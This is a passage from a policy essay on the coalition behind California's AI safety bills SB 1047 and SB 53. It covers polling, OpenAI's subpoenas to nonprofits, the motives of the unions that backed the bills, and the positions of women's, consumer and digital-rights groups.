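The campaign's most quoted evidence of public support was a poll in which 77 percent of California voters backed mandatory safety testing. For the poll, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters by phone and online from May 18 to 22, 2024, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 73 percent among both Republicans and independents. Two-thirds of voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety.

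The poll's published summary doesn't name the client. Wikipedia's article on SB 1047 credits the poll to a sponsor of the bill that works on "societal-scale risk", a description that fits the Center for AI Safety Action Fund much better than the other two co-sponsors.

Without naming SB 1047, the question described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. Voters heard no argument against the proposal and nothing about its cost, and most people will favor reasonable safeguards against biological weapons if they hear of no drawback.

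Critics complained about the wording of polls on SB 1047. In response, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, wrote a new poll in September 2024 with Dean Ball, a skeptic of the bill and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* named the bill, mentioned audits and a new state board, and gave arguments from each side. In the poll, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

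The same month, Economic Security California Action's parent organization commissioned YouGov to poll voters nationwide. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that YouGov used nearly the same description as the May poll. In another survey, from August 2024, Californians were told that some people expected "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" to drive companies and jobs away, and opponents outnumbered supporters.

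| Poll (2024) | Sample | Argument against the bill in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | None | 77% | Not given |
| Statewide survey, August | Likely California voters | Companies, investment and jobs may leave | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None | 78% | 12% |
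| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Power may become centralized and open-source AI may suffer | 62% | 25% |

The gap between 28 and 78 percent suggests that many voters had no firm opinion and reacted to whatever they had just read. The poll that AIPI and Ball wrote together is the best guide because neither side controlled the wording. It still shows clear majority support, including 53 percent of Republicans. A separate AIPI survey, *New Poll*, found a similar 59 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed.

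The campaign wasn't always careful with these numbers. YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80 percent said sign. The published results show no "not sure" option for that question, although 10 percent had chosen "not sure" on the one just before. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) put the 80 percent in its headline. *Help spread the word!*, a page asking social-media influencers to record videos for the campaign, claimed that 80 percent of Americans supported the regulation.

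None of these polls tested the idea that present harms and catastrophic risks belong in one campaign. The closest evidence is the distrust of AI companies in the May poll. When voters in the AIPI poll had to choose between two worries, 54 percent were more concerned about malicious use of AI, the safety groups' main fear, and 31 percent about concentrated power in large technology companies, the main fear of Economic Security California Action.

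### The letter from AI company employees

In September 2024, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, by the co-sponsors' count, signed a letter supporting SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill but told its staff they were free to sign a petition in favor of it.

The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' employees, but their support carried weight because they knew how their employers tested models and had little to gain by asking for more regulation of their own work. It also made the whistleblower provisions seem less abstract, since some employees evidently had concerns. However, the letter supported only the safety half of the argument. The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 fits the case for a joint campaign better because it named inequality and misinformation alongside loss of control, though it didn't endorse a bill.

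### The charge that wealthy donors were behind the campaign

Some opponents saw the coalition as a front for rich people who were worried about extinction. Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, responded on social media to a list of SB 1047 supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), some of them funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He wrote, "EA just doing EA things." According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, alleged in October 2025 that some safety advocates were secretly serving their own interests or those of billionaires.

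The charge is partly true. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and safety groups were a third of SB 1047's registered supporters in June 2024. Donors who care about human extinction helped build the organizations that brought the bill forward, and legislators had good reason to want to know that.

The other supporters weren't necessarily a front. SEIU California gets its money from workers' dues, and Economic Security California Action openly wanted something different from the bill. Among the bill's supporters, Olle said that a few wealthy technology companies had run a "multi-million dollar campaign" against SB 1047, and Hendrycks said venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill whatever was in it. By 2025, technology investors and AI companies had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, according to The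 Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Encode received one as well. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit in which Musk was trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure. Encode wasn't a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

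Kwon later published the nine requests made to Encode, and the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced them. They asked for:

- any documents on Musk's role in founding, funding or working with Encode, and any communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute;
- the name of every Encode donor, with the amount and date of each contribution;
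- all documents about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it, about any attempt to buy the company, and about Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI;
- all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. They included two safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, along with the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a community charity. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received one, as did Johnston personally. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had on SB 1047.

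Calvin said nothing publicly about the SB 53 request until October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he hadn't wanted SB 53 to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff.

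Kwon replied that subpoenas were routine in litigation. He said it was reasonable to ask why a safety organization had sided with Musk and whether a competitor was funding it, since Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He said lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and narrow the request in negotiation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments on aligning the bill with other standards. Calvin was much more critical of those comments. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Calvin believed this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

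OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for links to Musk, who was suing it and owned a rival company. Even Zvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, considered the request about Musk's donations reasonable. The request for everything on SB 53 is much harder to defend, because it covered Encode's private discussions with legislators whether or not they involved Musk. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, noted that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that Ekō, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the case. All four groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so the restructuring, more than SB 53, is the most likely reason for the subpoenas as a whole.

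The judge in the Musk case had doubts about the scale of OpenAI's demands as early as August. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that answering such broad requests, or fighting them in court, would be expensive for a small nonprofit. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. It objected to the requests and handed over nothing. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted, but insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute.

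Other civil-society groups sided with the recipients. Sacha Haworth directs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had not reported receiving a subpoena. She accused OpenAI of "lawfare" and said it was copying the political methods of Meta and Amazon. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company's conduct, writing that it should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

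The episode put safety groups, a community foundation and critics of large technology companies on the same side against a frontier developer, much as one would expect from the co-sponsors' argument. It couldn't have helped pass SB 53, because most of the public reaction came after the signing. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation called the subpoena her organization received a "fishing expedition", but thought the attention it attracted was distracting people from the question of who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

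## Why unions backed the bills

The co-sponsors explained at length why they wanted a joint campaign, but the unions that joined them said much less. Campaigners named five unions as supporters of SB 1047. Only SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, gave detailed reasons of its own, starting with fake pornographic images of actors. The other four registered a position, signed a letter with the co-sponsors or were only named in a press release.

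| Union | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Named signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Registered support by June | Registered support by July | None known |
| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote to Newsom on September 9 | No registered position | Shane Gusman (SB 1047) |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Named by the co-sponsors on September 29 | Signed a joint letter on August 7; registered support by September | Ivan Fernandez (SB 53) |
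| United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) | Named by the co-sponsors on September 29 | No registered position | None known |
| Iron Workers | Registered support by April; named by the co-sponsors on September 29 | Registered support by July; signed the joint letter | Keith Dunn (SB 53) |

### Four unions that said little

SEIU California registered support for SB 1047 and probably also spoke for it in person. In *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, a report for the technology site The Verge, Lovely (2024) counted SEIU among the bill's powerful supporters and linked to a recording of a committee hearing. The union's reasons are harder to find. Committee staff listed SEIU California without quoting it, and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the "arguments in support" section is entirely about a letter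 from Anthropic.

There is even less evidence for UFCW. Its members include supermarket workers, and it isn't on any of the committee lists for either bill. The co-sponsors named it as part of the coalition in a press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), which gives no date or reason for the union's support. The release defines the coalition loosely, also counting the California Legislature and 77 percent of the state's voters, a figure from a poll that didn't name the bill. UFCW may have written to Newsom after the committees finished, as SAG-AFTRA did, but the release doesn't show whether it did.

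The same release lists the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The Iron Workers were not on the June list, but the release suggests that they hadn't changed their minds. Their members put up the steel frames of large buildings, including data centers, so they could have had a reason to side with the AI companies.

The federation is the state body of the AFL-CIO, the main American alliance of unions. In 2024 the federation had more than 1,300 affiliated unions with over 2.3 million members. It began supporting SB 1047 after the June list and before the veto.

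In 2025 the federation and the Iron Workers signed a letter, published by Encode (2025), that does give reasons. Thirty-four people signed it on behalf of their organizations, including Ivan Fernandez for the federation and Keith Dunn for the Iron Workers, and sent it to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on August 7. SEIU California didn't sign, although it already supported SB 53.

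The letter argues that the bill would cost the state little compared with the harm from a catastrophe. It matches four recommendations from Newsom's working group, on safety protocols, published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblowers, with parts of SB 53. It also recommends CalCompute as a help to universities and startups. It does not discuss wages, layoffs, surveillance at work or collective bargaining, or mention the seats that the bill reserved for labor organizations on the CalCompute consortium.

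The three co-sponsors are listed first on the joint letter, and one of them probably wrote it. The two unions were evidently willing to put their names to a case based on catastrophic risk, but that case may not be what persuaded them. Organizations often sign a joint letter because they want the bill to pass and don't object to the wording.

### SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom

SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, stayed out of the debate over SB 1047 while the bill was in the Legislature, according to the entertainment trade paper Variety. Its Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom on September 9, 2024, eleven days after the final vote, asking him to sign the bill. The union posted a call for support on social media the next day.

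Gusman's letter described the bill's requirements for testing and for safeguards against AI-enabled disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. He then described the union's own experience, which was with deepfakes. People had used AI to make fake nude and pornographic images of SAG-AFTRA members and to steal performers' likenesses. He concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect both the union's members and the public, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step to get us there".

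SB 1047 would have done nothing about fake nude images, so the argument works only if deepfakes are a warning about AI in general. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, made this connection when he told Variety that the union had seen the dangers of one aspect of AI firsthand. The bill covered only the very powerful and expensive systems that could cause a mass disaster, and he asked why the state shouldn't build some basic safety protocols into those.

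Gusman sent the letter while two of the union's own bills were awaiting Newsom's decision. One was AB 2602, on contracts for digital replicas of performers. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, described it in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) as one of SAG-AFTRA's top legislative priorities. Newsom signed both bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters on September 17. SAG-AFTRA could have waited eight days, until its own bills were signed, before asking him to sign the more controversial SB 1047. Either its leaders cared enough about SB 1047 to take a small risk, or they already knew he would sign the other two.

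### How the 2023 strike shaped the union's view

SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and Lovely describes AI as perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. Many actors feared that studios would scan them once and then use the digital copy instead of hiring them again. Under the deal that ended the strike, a studio must get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica, and must pay for using it.

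The actor Jason Winston George, a board member who had been on the negotiating team, told Lovely that the strike had made members "very acutely aware" of how much AI would change. He called performers "the canaries in the coal mine", meaning that actors had run into AI early and other people would be next. He also said that he wasn't afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails.

The union's president, Fran Drescher, made a similar argument when Newsom signed the two replica bills. According to SAG-AFTRA, she said the new laws extended the protections that members had fought for the year before, and described AI as a threat to workers in all fields. She was talking about laws for performers, but a union leader who sees AI as a threat to all workers could easily come to support a bill about public safety.

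By 2024 the union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill it had supported outside its own industry. Because of the strike, it already had officers and staff who knew about AI, which most unions lacked.

A strike over AI wasn't enough to bring a union into the campaign, though. The Writers Guild of America had also gone on strike in 2023 amid worries about how studios would use AI, but Variety reported that Hollywood unions other than SAG-AFTRA did not get involved in SB 1047.

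### The artists' letter

On September 24, 2024, five days before the veto, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists the television producer Shonda Rhimes, the director Ava DuVernay and the actor Pedro Pascal among the signatories. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland also signed, along with SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and 12 members of its national board. By the day of the veto, the co-sponsors counted more than 180 artists as supporters.

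The letter thanked Newsom for the two replica laws and said that SB 1047, unlike them, was not about protecting artists but "about protecting everyone". The claim is fair in that the disasters the bill addressed, such as an epidemic or a failed power grid, would hurt people in every occupation. It is less accurate if "everyone" suggests protection from most of what people fear about AI, since SB 1047 would have done nothing for someone who lost a job to a chatbot.

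The actors had no special knowledge of biological weapons and didn't claim any in their letter, which relied on the industry's own engineers and on academics and policymakers. It also cited the open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The actors complained that the bill's "billionaire opponents" dismissed the dangers as fantasy, but they didn't mention Elon Musk, a billionaire who supported the bill.

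In the rest of the letter, the signatories reminded Newsom that they had voted for him and asked him to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". Several had supported him when opponents tried to remove him from office in a 2021 recall election, and the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

Individual artists gave different reasons. The director Adam McKay said for-profit technology companies were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight. The actor Mark Ruffalo thought it sensible to put basic guardrails on a new technology before it did harm. The actor Sean Astin, a SAG-AFTRA board member, sent Newsom his own letter, arguing that only SB 1047 would regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. In a video supporting the bill, the comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff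 and BS and marketing", but he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

It is unclear how much of this support was spontaneous. An anonymous source who was in contact with the celebrities and sympathetic to the effort told Lovely that one of the signatories had written the letter and that many of them had read the whole bill. The campaign's *Help spread the word!* page offered talking points and draft scripts, and the co-sponsors' press release on the veto listed a contact at the Center for AI Safety for interviews with SAG-AFTRA's leaders. A campaign can help people who already agree with it, and a well-known actor has little need for a lobbying group to get attention. But because the campaign offered this help, the number of celebrity videos is a poor measure of how many artists would have spoken up on their own.

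The same anonymous source said some of the celebrities felt "played" by Newsom. They suspected he had signed the replica bills with great publicity to make people think he had dealt with AI, while planning to veto the bill they cared about most. Others still trusted him. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt continued to argue in *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* that AI safety was a present problem, not science fiction.

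### Catastrophe, company power or a precedent

Fear of catastrophe was part of the unions' case. It dominates the 2025 joint letter, and Gusman's letter introduces it by describing cyberattacks and biological weapons. George compared the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, to the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. These statements contain almost no labor demands, so they are hard to dismiss as a cover for them.

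Even so, the unions seem to have accepted catastrophe as a reason from others more than they arrived at it themselves. When a SAG-AFTRA representative spoke from the union's own experience, it was about deepfakes and replicas. The California Labor Federation's *Labor’s 2024 Legislative Priorities Reflect the Urgency to Shape the Future* (2024), published in April under the name the federation then used, covers job loss, driverless trucks and self-checkout machines but not catastrophic risk.

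That announcement is much better evidence of hostility to technology companies. The federation's leader, Lorena Gonzalez, said corporations and tech companies were playing by their own rules and amassing wealth "while workers struggle to get by". SAG-AFTRA also had a recent grievance. In August 2024 Newsom made a deal with Google that ended two proposals to charge large platforms to fund local journalism, one of which the union had supported. When Joely Fisher urged him to sign SB 1047, she said that guardrails on "Big Tech" wouldn't stifle innovation.

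But distrust of the industry doesn't explain why a union would pick these particular bills, and the 2025 letter contains little of it. The federation and the Iron Workers signed a text that praised AI's potential in education and science and called SB 53's requirements for companies minimal. A union that mainly wanted to confront technology companies could have asked for more.

The wish to set a precedent fits SAG-AFTRA's statements best. Gusman's phrase "first step" makes little sense otherwise, since the bill didn't address the harms he described. If California could hold AI developers responsible for the worst possible outcomes, they would find it harder to argue that the state shouldn't regulate their products at all. That would help a union with 18 other AI bills to follow. Lovely also thought the precedent was a likely motive for both the union's letter and the industry's fierce opposition.

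In 2025 three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry, which they warned would set a poor precedent. They preferred to rely on existing law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. Unions have good reason to favor extending such protections, but none of them makes this argument in its own statements on SB 53. The precedent is a plausible motive for the federation and the Iron Workers, but there is no direct evidence for it.

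### What the bills offered workers

SB 53 contains a few benefits for labor, most of them in the plans for CalCompute. Three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute consortium are for "impacted workforce labor organizations", and the Speaker of the Assembly fills them. SB 1047 had not guaranteed labor a specific number of seats.

The consortium must also write a report for the Legislature. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, the report has to do three things that matter to public employees:

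- analyze the state's technology workforce and recommend fair ways to strengthen it;
- explain what part CalCompute could play in that;
- recommend how the state can give priority to its current public-sector workers when it builds and runs the cluster.

SB 53 requires CalCompute to have its own staff to operate and maintain the system and train its users. Public employees' unions often make this kind of demand to keep work from going to outside contractors. SEIU California had the clearest interest in the requirement because SEIU's locals include the union of California State University employees.

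These benefits were too small to be the main reason for supporting the bill. Labor's representatives would be a minority on a body that makes recommendations about a cluster the state hasn't funded. UFCW and SAG-AFTRA had no obvious use for a public computing cluster, and the joint letter doesn't mention the labor seats, which suggests that the federation didn't think they were worth advertising. The seats may have helped a union official justify signing on, and they would have given unions a say if CalCompute ever went ahead.

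Whistleblower protection is closer to what unions normally do. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports.

Few members of these five unions could use the protection, since it covers only safety staff at a handful of AI companies. But a union can support the principle that employees should be able to report danger without losing their jobs, even in workplaces where it has no members.

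### How hard the unions worked

The unions seem to have been less committed to SB 1047 and SB 53 than to their own bills. The federation sponsored 17 bills in 2024, at least five of them on AI or automation: AB 2602 on performers' likenesses, SB 1220 on public call centers, SB 1446 on retail self-checkout, and two bills on driverless vehicles. SB 1047 was not among the 17, although Wiener had introduced it two months before the federation published its list.

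SAG-AFTRA did more than the other four unions for SB 1047. It wrote to the governor and asked its members for support, and its top officers signed the artists' letter. The co-sponsors' release lists four SAG-AFTRA leaders as available for interviews and no one from the other unions. In the same release, Wiener credits "Hollywood", women's groups and youth activists, but neither his statement nor the co-sponsors' statements mention unions.

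SAG-AFTRA sent people to Sacramento for its own bills. CalMatters' *Screen Actors Guild*, a page recording the union's lobbying, shows Gusman testifying on AB 1856 in April 2024, on AB 1836 in May, and on AB 2602 and a bill about unemployment insurance for strikers in June. In July the union's Los Angeles president, Jodi Long, testified for AB 1836, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored. She wanted to stop studios from turning dead performers into what SAG-AFTRA (2024) called "unpaid digital puppets". Gusman was at the Capitol repeatedly while SB 1047 was moving through the Legislature, but the union took no part in the debate over that bill until September.

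Starting late may have been a good use of limited effort. By then the uncertainty was over Newsom's decision, and SAG-AFTRA had more influence with him than with most legislators. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like SB 1047, the outcome can depend on how persuasive the last caller is. A letter from a union whose headquarters he was about to visit could matter more than testimony in June.

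SAG-AFTRA's absence from all of the SB 53 lists in 2025 is harder to reconcile with deep commitment. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, who had both signed the artists' letter, still led the union for most of that campaign. Astin, who had written to Newsom on his own about SB 1047, was president by October 2025, when the union thanked the governor for a new law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. That year SAG-AFTRA also sponsored AB 412, on the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and Gusman testified for it. The union may have thought SB 53 would pass without its help, since the bill was less controversial than SB 1047. It probably also gave priority to its own bills.

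On October 3, 2025, a few days after Newsom signed SB 53, a coalition asked him to sign SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated decisions. The letter's signers include at least eight unions that are not on SB 53's list, among them those of California's nurses, firefighters, teachers, machinists and school employees (EFF 2025). Some of them may have left SB 53 to the federation, whose signature can stand for many affiliates, but they signed in their own names for SB 7, which affected their members directly.

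None of the letters and news reports on the two safety bills mentions a union spending money on them. No union registered opposition, so the unions don't seem to have faced much internal conflict. The Iron Workers were the only building trades union to register support, and the statewide building trades council is not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

Unions could have applied more pressure than they did. In February 2026, when Newsom was a likely presidential candidate, union leaders from California, the early primary states and national organizations met in Sacramento and warned him that their campaign support would depend on his position on AI, according to CalMatters' *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026). The unions' written statements on SB 1047 and SB 53 contain no such threat.

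## Civil-rights, women's, consumer and digital-rights groups

Some of the women's, consumer and digital-rights groups gave fuller reasons for their positions than most of the unions did. Two women's groups supported SB 1047 partly because they expected an AI disaster to hurt vulnerable people most. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate abuses, wanted to hold AI companies to promises they had already made. The Electronic Frontier Foundation offered to support the bill only if Wiener cut it down to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The country's best-known civil-rights organizations aren't on the lists.

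### Disasters that fall hardest on the vulnerable

In September 2024 the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her each wrote to Newsom asking him to sign SB 1047. NOW is the largest feminist organization in the United States, with about 500,000 members. Fund Her is a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California. The Verge first published both letters with its article *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*.

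NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts had described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Her claim could be true even if no AI system discriminated against anyone, because existing inequality is enough. In a long blackout, someone who depends on a ventilator at home is in danger much sooner than a neighbor who can drive to a hotel. In an epidemic, a nursing-home aide can't stay home the way an office worker can.

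With this argument, a women's group could support a bill on catastrophic risk without changing its mission. But the same reasoning applies to earthquakes and floods, so it isn't enough to establish that AI deserves a group's limited time. To conclude that, NOW had to trust the experts who thought an AI disaster was likely enough to worry about. The argument also fails for human extinction, the worst case, because everyone would die. It works best for disasters that kill some people and leave others unharmed, which include most of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

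Nunes had other reasons too. She told The Verge that NOW worried about how unregulated AI could affect women, and the group had previously supported bans on deepfakes made without consent. She saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Like the actors, she reminded Newsom of his supporters, writing that women had repeatedly voted for him partly because he had stood up to lobbyists on reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave.

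Fund Her, a political committee with no background in AI safety, was more explicit about catastrophe. Its letter described a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for guardrails. The committee gave this as a reason to support the bill, though the co-sponsors had spent months telling people that they could support it without believing in such a scenario. Fund Her's founder, Valerie McGinty, also compared AI with social media, which she said had harmed children in ways that were hard to reverse.

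The Latino Community Foundation, a grantmaker that supports Latino-led organizations, registered its support by June 2024. Neither the committee analysis nor The Verge's report gives its reasons, so it is unclear whether the foundation shared NOW's concern about unequal exposure.

### Holding companies to their promises

In the summer of 2024, Consumer Watchdog published a post on its website by Justin Kloczko, *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, that discussed SB 1047. Kloczko asked readers to imagine that the law had required companies like Facebook to show, 20 years earlier, that their products were safe. He blamed the lack of such a law for disrupted elections and widespread damage to mental health. He also described SB 1047's aim as preventing AI-enabled crime and weapons of mass destruction.

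AI developers had already agreed, in voluntary national and international commitments, to do most of what the bill required. Kloczko's main argument was that they were fighting it because they didn't want anyone to enforce those commitments, and he wrote that the bill was "calling their bluff". This argument didn't depend on how likely a catastrophe was. The law would add little burden for companies that intended to keep their promises, and the public needed it in case they didn't.

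The comparison with Facebook is weaker. A version of SB 1047 written for social media in 2004 would probably have left Facebook unregulated, because teenagers' depression and misleading political posts don't fit the bill's definition of critical harm. The history of social media is a good argument for regulating a technology early, but it doesn't show that regulators should start with catastrophic risks.

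The same post covered SB 1047 alongside bills on children's data, discrimination by automated systems, election deepfakes and driverless trucks. Consumer Watchdog evidently didn't feel it had to choose between SB 1047 and bills on present harms. This is only mild evidence against the distraction argument, because writing a few paragraphs and a support letter takes far less work than drafting a bill and finding votes for it.

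### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, 2024, almost three months before Assembly staff listed the group as "support if amended". In the letter, Hayley Tsukayama, EFF's associate director of legislative activism, briefly made the distraction argument, writing that focusing on long-term catastrophe "unfortunately pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". Tsukayama offered no evidence for this and spent most of the letter on the bill's wording.

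She first objected to the bill's vague terms. It required developers to report a model that engaged in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" but didn't define the phrase. It also covered other threats as severe as the ones it listed, without explaining who would decide which threats qualified. EFF feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply.

Tsukayama's second objection was to criminal penalties for developers whose "positive safety determinations" turned out to be wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described such a determination as a finding that a developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. A developer that couldn't make the finding could still train the model if it followed the bill's safety rules, and committee staff expected most developers to be in that position. Those who did make the finding had to certify it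 under penalty of perjury. Tsukayama called this a harsh penalty for failing to predict the future, but that overstates the danger, because perjury requires knowingly swearing to something false. Her complaint about vagueness still applies, because developers would find it hard to certify honestly that they had met an undefined standard.

To show how hard it is to make a model safe, she borrowed an example from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A hacker can ask a model to write an email telling someone to open an attachment. The email is harmless in itself, and the hacker adds the malicious attachment separately, so a developer could prevent this only by stopping the model from writing emails. This is a good objection to making developers responsible for everything their customers do, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where the request itself can reveal the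 danger.

Her third concern was privacy. The bill included a "know your customer" rule like those for banks. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify certain customers, keep records for seven years and show them to the state on request. By June, the rule applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. That much computing power would cost around $100 million, so the records would mostly have been about companies rather than private individuals.

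EFF liked CalCompute and asked Wiener to limit the bill to it. EFF also urged the state to fund the cluster in full, so that it wouldn't depend on the companies it was supposed to compete with. The table compares EFF's objections and requests with the version of SB 1047 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered in June, and with SB 53 as the same committee described it just before the final vote.

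| EFF's objection or request | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" is undefined | Phrase gone | Phrase absent; four types of incident defined |
| Catch-all for threats of similar severity | Kept, with "harms" instead of "threats" | None |
| Criminal penalties over safety determinations | Determinations gone; compliance certificates still under penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only |
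| Customer records kept by computing clusters | Kept | None |
| Unclear state power to shut down models | Court could order a shutdown after harm or an imminent threat | No shutdown power |
| Full public funding for CalCompute | Not guaranteed; private donations allowed | Not guaranteed; University of California may accept donations |
| Limit the bill to CalCompute | No | No |

EFF therefore got a few of its smaller changes in 2024 but not the main one, and even the smaller changes may have had little to do with EFF. Assembly staff explained the removal of the safety determination, by then called a "limited duty exemption" in the bill, by quoting the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about it. Removing it also made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to follow the safety rules. Anthropic had more success that summer. It proposed, among other things,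 punishing companies for causing catastrophes rather than enforcing the rules before any harm occurred, and Wiener said his August amendments took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

SB 53 addressed more of EFF's specific objections than the amended SB 1047 did. The April 2025 version was close to the bill EFF had asked for, because it contained CalCompute and whistleblower protections but not yet the transparency rules. EFF still wasn't on that month's list of supporters. It might have taken a conditional position that staff didn't print, since one California Senate committee tells advocates that it doesn't list "support if amended" positions. But the Assembly committee listed such positions in 2024, and EFF isn't on its SB 53 lists either. In October 2025 EFF published the coalition letter in favor of SB 7, the bill on employers' use of automated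 decisions, which suggests that it was focused on present harms by then.

### Oakland Privacy and Mozilla

Oakland Privacy also offered conditional support for SB 1047, but the committee's analysis doesn't list the changes the group wanted. It may have wanted to change the rule on customer records, since it opposes surveillance and fully supported SB 53, which has no such rule. But SB 53 also lacks several other provisions of SB 1047, so this is only a guess.

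On August 8, 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but thought the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Open-source AI models are ones that anyone can download and change. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that releases them, Hugging Face is a company that hosts them, and Mozilla is the organization behind the Firefox browser.

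By then legislators had made some concessions to open-source developers. The June amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies that a developer controlled and gave the open-source community a seat on the new Board of Frontier Models. When the bill was on its way to Newsom, Mozilla (2024) still objected that the board would oversee the computing thresholds without any duty to update them "as AI proves safe". Mozilla asked him to pursue alternatives that would address "concrete AI risks", which in practice meant asking for a veto.

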